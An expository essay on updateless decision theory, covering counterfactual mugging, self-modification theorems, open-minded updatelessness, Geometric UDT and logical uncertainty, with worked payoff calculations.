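When the event is tails, the agent's choice can't affect whether it happens, because that depends only on the coin. But in the heads row, the agent's choice alone determines whether it gets $10,000 or nothing, which breaks the second condition. So the agent does not observe tails in Garrabrant's sense, however clearly it can see the coin. If Omega paid $10,000 after heads regardless of the agent's choice, both entries in that row would be the same and the agent would observe tails.

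The case where Alice has a low card fails for the same reason, since her loss with a high card depends on what she would do with a low one. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent's choice affects whether the first box is full, which violates the first condition.

Garrabrant calls this application of the mathematics speculative and also suggests a looser use for it. Someone who sees how a coin landed might assume that their decision has no effect on worlds where it landed the other way. This assumption may be only approximately true, but an agent smaller than its environment has to work with approximations.

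### Which evidence does the predictor use?

An agent may have good reason to update on some of its observations but not the rest. Demski and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In their version, Omega asks for $10 after heads and may give the agent $100 after tails. Every possible bias is equally likely at the start, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the toss that counts.

Suppose that Omega predicts what the agent would do if the coin landed heads after the *same* practice tosses that it has actually seen. If h is the probability of heads given those tosses, a policy of paying is worth

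−10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h.

This is positive when h is below 10/11, so the agent should estimate h from the practice tosses, just as an updateful agent would. If all n practice tosses land heads, the probability of another head is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This equals 10/11 after nine heads and exceeds it after ten, at which point the agent should refuse to pay.

Now suppose that Omega considers every run of practice tosses the agent *might* have seen. After tails, it gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying when asked. By being willing to pay after ten heads in a row, the agent slightly improves its chance of a reward in worlds where the practice tosses went quite differently. Let w be the probability of seeing ten heads in a row, given that the final toss lands heads. Averaged over all the possible biases, the final toss is equally likely to land either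 way, so being willing to pay after this run is worth

½ × 100w − ½ × 10w = 45w.

The same sum, with a different w, is positive for any other run. The agent should therefore pay regardless of what it has seen, as though the coin were fair.

Demski and colleagues conclude that a UDT 1.1 agent acts as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when Omega takes that information into account in its prediction. In the second version, the agent still remembers the ten heads but has nothing to gain by letting them change its response.

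### Would the agent want to change its decision theory?

An agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to abandon a theory that would make it refuse future Omegas. Demski and colleagues ask whether a UDT agent would have any such reason to abandon UDT. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them.

The model includes self-modifying actions, which force the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways. For each of these, there is another action in which the agent only pretends to modify itself. A robot, for instance, could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or pretend to. So every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside, in which the agent pretends to modify itself and then chooses the same responses anyway.

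If the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, then a policy that involves self-modification is exactly as good as one that produces the same behaviour without it. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, since an environment could otherwise punish agents just for staying as they are.

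Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent makes all its choices in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. Realistic agents can't plan that far ahead and have to do some new thinking in each situation. An earlier self therefore needs a reason to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect because it deals with one response at a time, but an agent stuck on the red button might want to rewrite itself. The theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases by assuming, in addition to fairness, that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as the action it would take itself. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues call the added assumption bold and unjustifiable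 because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

They also prove a version in which the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 but not what it will choose, so it has to reason about its later choices. This version assumes that each self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger another modification, and that forcing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway. The agent must also be sure that its separate choices will fit together, and must expect its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best one it could force now. Under these assumptions, it gains nothing by modifying itself to force a response.

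Demski and colleagues consider the limits on self-modification severe, and they compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present all these results as mathematical sketches.

The theorems allow a UDT agent to be indifferent to modifying itself, so they don't guarantee that it will stay the same. They also evaluate every modification using the agent's own prior. An agent with a foolish prior can satisfy the assumptions as easily as one with a sensible prior, and would be just as content with how it makes decisions.

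### The counterfactual that remains

Either version of UDT requires an agent to know what would happen if it followed a policy it may never adopt, so the difficulty with action counterfactuals remains. If a UDT 1.1 agent were already certain of its policy, E[u | π\* = π] would be undefined for every other policy, as in the five-and-ten problem. Demski and colleagues rely on the agent not yet knowing the details of its own policy, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee sensible answers about the alternatives.

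McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for UDT 1.1 that makes the missing piece easy to see. The expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

E is now a complete history of how things might go, and the sum runs over all such histories. U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f. M contains all the counterfactual claims, and the formula doesn't specify how to obtain it. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for working out the likely consequences of its choices, and left open how to build one.

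Nesov's story specifies M by stipulating that Omega is never wrong. The card game leaves M unspecified, and people who disagree about what Alice should hold fixed are disagreeing about M. Under UDT 1.1, Alice should hide a low card if she thinks Bob's estimate depends on her policy, and show it if she thinks he will say ½ for a hidden card regardless of her policy.

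## What happens when the agent could not foresee what it would observe?

Updateless decision theory judges every response by the agent's prior, so the prior has to cover whatever the agent goes on to observe. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Alice can do that in the card game because there are only two cards. An embedded agent can't, because it is smaller than its world and has no room for even one complete, accurate model of it. Sooner or later it has to think of something its earlier self never considered or planned for.

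Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. A chess player who gives an opponent's move a 1% chance can still prepare for it, but a beginner who has never heard of castling assigns it no probability at all, and so has nothing to update when the opponent castles.

### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two ways for an updateless agent to react when it thinks of something new. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, although this could be impossible if a newly discovered rule forbids the planned move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior.

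When an observation makes an open-minded agent think of a new possibility, the agent adds it to its list and gives it the probability it should have had *before* the observation. The agent doesn't count whatever brought the possibility to mind as evidence for it. This differs from updating, in which an agent starts with a fixed list of possibilities and shifts probability towards those that fit what it saw.

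Macé and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In their version, a predictor works out how Alice will respond and then moves first. Alice sees this move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. She plans to dare whatever the predictor does, because a predictor who foresees this will swerve.

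Then the predictor dares. It now occurs to Alice that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare no matter what she would do. Let c be the prior probability that she thinks she should have given to this. If she swerves when the predictor dares, a normal predictor will foresee it and dare too, so she gets −1 either way:

value of always daring = −10c

value of swerving if the predictor dares = −1

Swerving is the better policy if c is above 1/10. If c is 1/20, an open-minded Alice dares and crashes, since only a crazy predictor would have dared against her. An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, because the predictor has already dared and she now loses 1 by swerving instead of 10 by daring.

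Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should set c. She might treat both kinds of predictor as equally likely, or consider what sort of evolution would produce drivers who like to crash. Some philosophers and economists favour a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between her old probabilities the same. This rule doesn't determine c, however, and its critics argue that a new possibility can change those ratios.

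Open-mindedness also gives the predictor an opening. A normal predictor who knows that Alice will revise her prior can dare on purpose, to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Suppose she sets c at one half:

| What Alice does when the predictor dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her plan and dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Revises her prior and swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

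Swerving is best by her revised prior, but it lets a normal predictor take 1 from her, which he couldn't have done if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot always both follow a policy that is optimal by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They also define a cautious agent that revises its plan only when nobody can exploit the revision. In this game, the cautious agent keeps daring and averages −5. They prefer the agent that swerves, which is reasonable with these numbers because the cautious agent avoids a small loss to normal predictors by crashing into every crazy one.

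An open-minded agent may still want to become closed-minded, because revising plans takes computation and the agent may expect to acquire beliefs that it would now reject. Other agents may also find a fixed plan easier to predict, which makes it a more effective threat.

### An agent that never learns

An updateless agent can go wrong because its prior leaves out some possibilities. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that it can also go wrong by taking other possibilities seriously forever.

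Demski imagines an agent that pays Omega $100 after tails, as UDT recommends. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the *same* toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid after tails. Under the prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first. After a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000, yet it values its policy over that period at +$495,000 because it still gives heads a probability of one half.

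Demski expects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. But the example adds little to the original mugging, which could equally have involved payment in instalments. Demski later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition.

A stronger example is Lizard World. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and 50% to living in a world run by lizards, who value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They pay a reward R to any agent whose policy is the one an updateful theory would recommend, including on Earth. If the agent is on Earth and meets Nesov's Omega, its prior gives

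value of paying = ½ × $4,950 = $2,475

value of refusing = ½ × R.

The agent refuses if R is more than $4,950. It refuses even though it can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards, because UDT never removes Lizard World from the calculation. So the usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging depends on the assumption that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski thinks this is a large assumption, since an agent has to start with a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

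The lizards play the same role in the argument as No-mega, the predictor that rewards people who would refuse Omega, and one reader gave the same answer, that for every world that rewards refusal there may be another that rewards payment. Demski accepted that the original wording had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. Another reader objected that any agent can be misled by its prior. Someone who is sure that God will reward them after death for not eating apples will never eat them, whether or not they update. That is true, but an updateful agent can at least dismiss Lizard World by looking around.

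*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* sets out a condition called *eventual learning*, which requires an agent to eventually accept each fact. Let P_t be the agent's beliefs after updating on all its observations up to time t. At time t the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) is a time no later than t that advances without limit. The agent is fully updateful if f(t) = t, and would follow ordinary UDT if f(t) stayed at 0.

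Suppose an agent always reasons from the beliefs it held ten weeks ago. If Omega keeps using the result of one coin toss, the agent pays for about ten weeks and then stops, because its ten-week-old beliefs then include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because those beliefs never include the latest toss. The agent also stops caring what lizards would do ten weeks after it finds out that it lives on Earth. Demski uses this condition mainly to show how UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't insist that rational agents satisfy it.

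### Would such an agent modify itself?

In the post's dialogue, an imaginary critic objects that any agent that updates, however slowly, has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. At the start, for example, our ten-week agent would prefer to be an agent that keeps paying. The critic adds that UDT departs from the best play within a branch only when there is a good reason to, and that eventual learning requires the agent to ignore that reason.

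Demski replies that nobody had shown that UDT agents would avoid modifying themselves either. An agent with a very broad prior might well modify itself out of ignorance, and if people can see that UDT has trouble learning, a rational agent could see it too. A theorem that Demski and colleagues published the following year counts against this guess. It implies that in a fair environment a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if its prior is foolish. But a UDT 1.1 agent compares all its policies in advance, which an agent can't do if it can't foresee its situations. Their theorems about UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time, need stronger assumptions.

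Demski's other reply, which is more convincing, is that a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior. The critic answers that an agent has to trust its own prior, because by its own calculations no other set of beliefs would serve it better. Demski points out that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. A patient can believe that her doctor's opinions about her illness are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and an agent can think the same of its own future beliefs. It could in principle treat those future beliefs as one more thing to observe and plan a response to each possible set of them, but in practice its present beliefs would have to contain every state of mind it might later reach, including ones as large as its present mind or larger.

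Demski also asks what prior people should give to an AI that follows UDT. Suppose they have narrowed their own prior to two candidates, and the AI will be able to tell which is right. They would want it to act on what it finds, especially if a compromise between the two would be disastrous according to the correct one. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

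### Bargaining between hypotheses

The 2024 post had no definite rule for when to update. Demski proposed one in *Geometric UDT* (2025), which treats the hypotheses in a prior as if they were parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent falls back on the policy b that an updateful theory would choose. Otherwise it chooses the policy π that maximises the product

(V₁(π) − V₁(b)) × (V₂(π) − V₂(b)) × …

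Here V₁(π) is the expected utility of π if the first hypothesis is true, and likewise for the other hypotheses. Each bracket is the gain over the fallback if one hypothesis is true, and none may be negative. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution.

Demski's example is an AI that has to learn what humans value. It considers puppies and rainbows equally likely, and will find out which is right within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whichever one humans value averages 95, which is better than making rainbows regardless (50) or puppies regardless (45). So UDT learns in this case.

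The result changes if the hypotheses are what Demski calls "nosy neighbors", which place value on what happens in worlds where they are false. This is less odd than it sounds. One world can contain a detailed simulation of another, and someone can care about patterns in abstract mathematics that nobody has ever drawn. Suppose each hypothesis counts both worlds equally:

| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Average |
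|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows even when it is certain that humans want puppies. Geometric UDT doesn't, because the fallback already guarantees the puppy hypothesis 90, and always making rainbows would leave that hypothesis with nothing.

A reader thought that UDT was right here, since rainbows are easier to make and, under either hypothesis about people's values, it doesn't matter which world the thing they value is made in. Demski answered that this would be correct if people really cared half about each outcome. If they are instead unsure what their true values are, always making rainbows risks an avoidable disaster. Geometric UDT guarantees that they do at least as well as with an updateful AI, whatever their true values are. They may still do worse than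 under UDT, since people who turn out to value rainbows get 100 instead of 200.

This rule's recommendation to someone facing Omega depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. In Nesov's version of the mugging, if "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay because paying would leave it $100 below the fallback under tails. If a single hypothesis describes the whole game, including a fair coin, the agent pays because it gains $4,950 on average. In the symmetric version, it always pays because it gains $9,900 under both heads and tails. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability to make the division matter less, but no weighting would make the agent accept a loss under tails when tails is a separate hypothesis.

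Lizard World is awkward for a similar reason. The lizards reward the fallback policy, so paying Omega on Earth would leave the agent worse off under the Lizard World hypothesis. However improbable that hypothesis was, it could block the payment unless the agent could make up the loss in some other way. If the payment were blocked, the agent would do no worse than an updateful one, but it would lose the benefit of being updateless. Demski acknowledges a related flaw. If policies have exactly opposite utilities under two hypotheses, no policy is an improvement under both, so the product can't rise above zero and the agent becomes indifferent to changes that would be improvements under all the others. Such changes don't exist if every hypothesis has an exact opposite.

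### When the coin is a digit of pi

So far the agent has been uncertain because it lacked information about the world. It can also be uncertain about something that follows from what it already knows but that it hasn't computed. This is called *logical uncertainty*. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the digit been odd.

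An agent that hasn't computed the digit may give odd and even a probability of one half each, and would then want to commit to paying. If it treats this uncertainty just like uncertainty about a coin, it should still pay after working out that the digit is odd. The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that such an agent would need a fixed "logical prior" and would have to keep paying even when the answer looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

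It is hard to say what that prior should be. An agent can reason well before a coin is tossed, but before it has done any mathematics, it reasons badly about everything. Demski and colleagues work with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. They describe the "prior" of an agent that uses this method as terrible, because its early beliefs can be almost anything. If the agent chooses a policy at that stage, it may not even understand Omega's offer. If it thinks long enough to compute the digit, it no longer sees any point in paying.

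Demski found no clear stopping point between the two in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*. Suppose the offer depends on whether some very large number is prime. The agent can see at a glance whether the number is even, and can check almost as fast whether it is a multiple of three. Many further tests would each give it a little more information, and there is no clear point at which it should stop testing and decide.

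How Omega chose the statement also matters. A reader pointed out that Omega might search for false statements that are complicated enough to look uncertain, and offer a reward only if the statement is true. An agent should refuse to pay this Omega even if it can't tell whether a given statement is true. Demski added that if Omega picks true and false statements equally often, paying can be a good policy even when the agent sees at once that the statement contradicts itself.

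Another reader tried to make the problem precise using proofs of different lengths. The agent can find only short proofs. The predictor can find medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent, but determining the digit takes a long one. The predictor pays out if the digit is even and it can prove "if the digit is odd, the agent pays". The agent does pay in this set-up, but it can't work out what would happen if it refused, because it doesn't know that the digit is hard to compute. If a medium proof showed that the digit is even, the predictor could prove any statement beginning "if the digit is odd", and would reward even agents that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no such proof exists. That is at least as hard as proving that its own logic contains no contradiction up to that length, which an agent limited to short proofs can't do.

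Demski replied that the agent doesn't need a proof. It could learn from experience that digits like this one take a long time to compute, or rely on cryptographers' assumptions about which problems are hard. If it has no such grounds, it is right to suspect that the digit might be easy to compute and that the predictor might find it. The reader accepted that this might work, and suggested that the agent think for a short fixed time and then choose a program to take over from it. But this brings back the difficulty with early beliefs, since an agent that has thought only briefly may choose a terrible program.

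### What does an agent observe when it thinks?

UDT needs a list of possible observations before it can compare policies. But an agent may change its mind just by thinking, without new input, so it is unclear what it has observed. Demski and colleagues add that a list of the facts it knows wouldn't be enough, since its knowledge also depends on which inferences it has drawn from them. They propose treating the agent's entire state of belief as its observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every set of beliefs the agent might hold.

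This makes the observations enormous. To compare policies, the agent needs a probability for each belief state it might reach. But at any moment logical induction gives probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of the statements it covers. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for assigning probabilities to such long statements, under which the agent's changes of mind again count as updates on observations. Demski and colleagues say that this solves the problem of size, but the agent must also form sensible beliefs about what would follow from its responses to these belief states. They have conjectures about how to do this but no theorem. They would like an agent that acts as if it had updated on its own thinking whenever that is to its advantage, as UDT already does with practice tosses of a biased coin.

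### Does an updateless agent need to avoid information?

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on the logical version of UDT, argued in 2024 that no theory will remove the difficulty completely, because learning more conflicts with committing early. An agent that learns more can respond better to its situation. But once its action depends on what it learns, others can influence that action by choosing what it finds.

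Soto's example is also Chicken. A driver who waits to see whether her opponent dares, and swerves if he does, invites him to dare. She may lose her advantage just by thinking about what he is likely to do, if he can foresee where her thoughts will lead. So she has a reason to commit before thinking any further. If he reasons the same way, both commit to daring when they know least about each other, and they crash. Letting her learn everything and decide afterwards which information to use doesn't solve the problem, because her opponent can exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and she is still acting on her prior if it doesn't.

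Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that this gets updateless reasoning backwards. An updateless agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so learning something can't make it act against that past self's wishes, and it never needs to stay ignorant. Updateful agents are the ones that information can harm, because they may abandon a good plan when they learn something.

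Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn freely, and admitted having caricatured such agents as afraid of information. On Soto's account, the trade-off is about which information the agent should let its *actions* depend on. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently and may end up in conflict.

One reader suggested that agents should update on their own computations but not on what they observe. Such an agent would pay Omega when a coin landed tails, but would refuse to pay when the outcome depended on a digit of pi that it had already worked out. It would never have a reason to stop thinking, and the reader was willing to lose the occasional reward in logical muggings, which seem rare. Soto doubted that computing can be sharply separated from observing, and warned that other agents might exploit an agent that follows this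 rule by committing before they think.

Yudkowsky's reply is right about an agent whose prior covers the situation it meets. Such an agent can look at anything, because it can ignore whatever its plan tells it to ignore. But the reply doesn't help Alice when she first thinks of a crazy predictor. She has no wish to avoid the thought, but her past self left no instructions for it, so she has to decide what they should have been.
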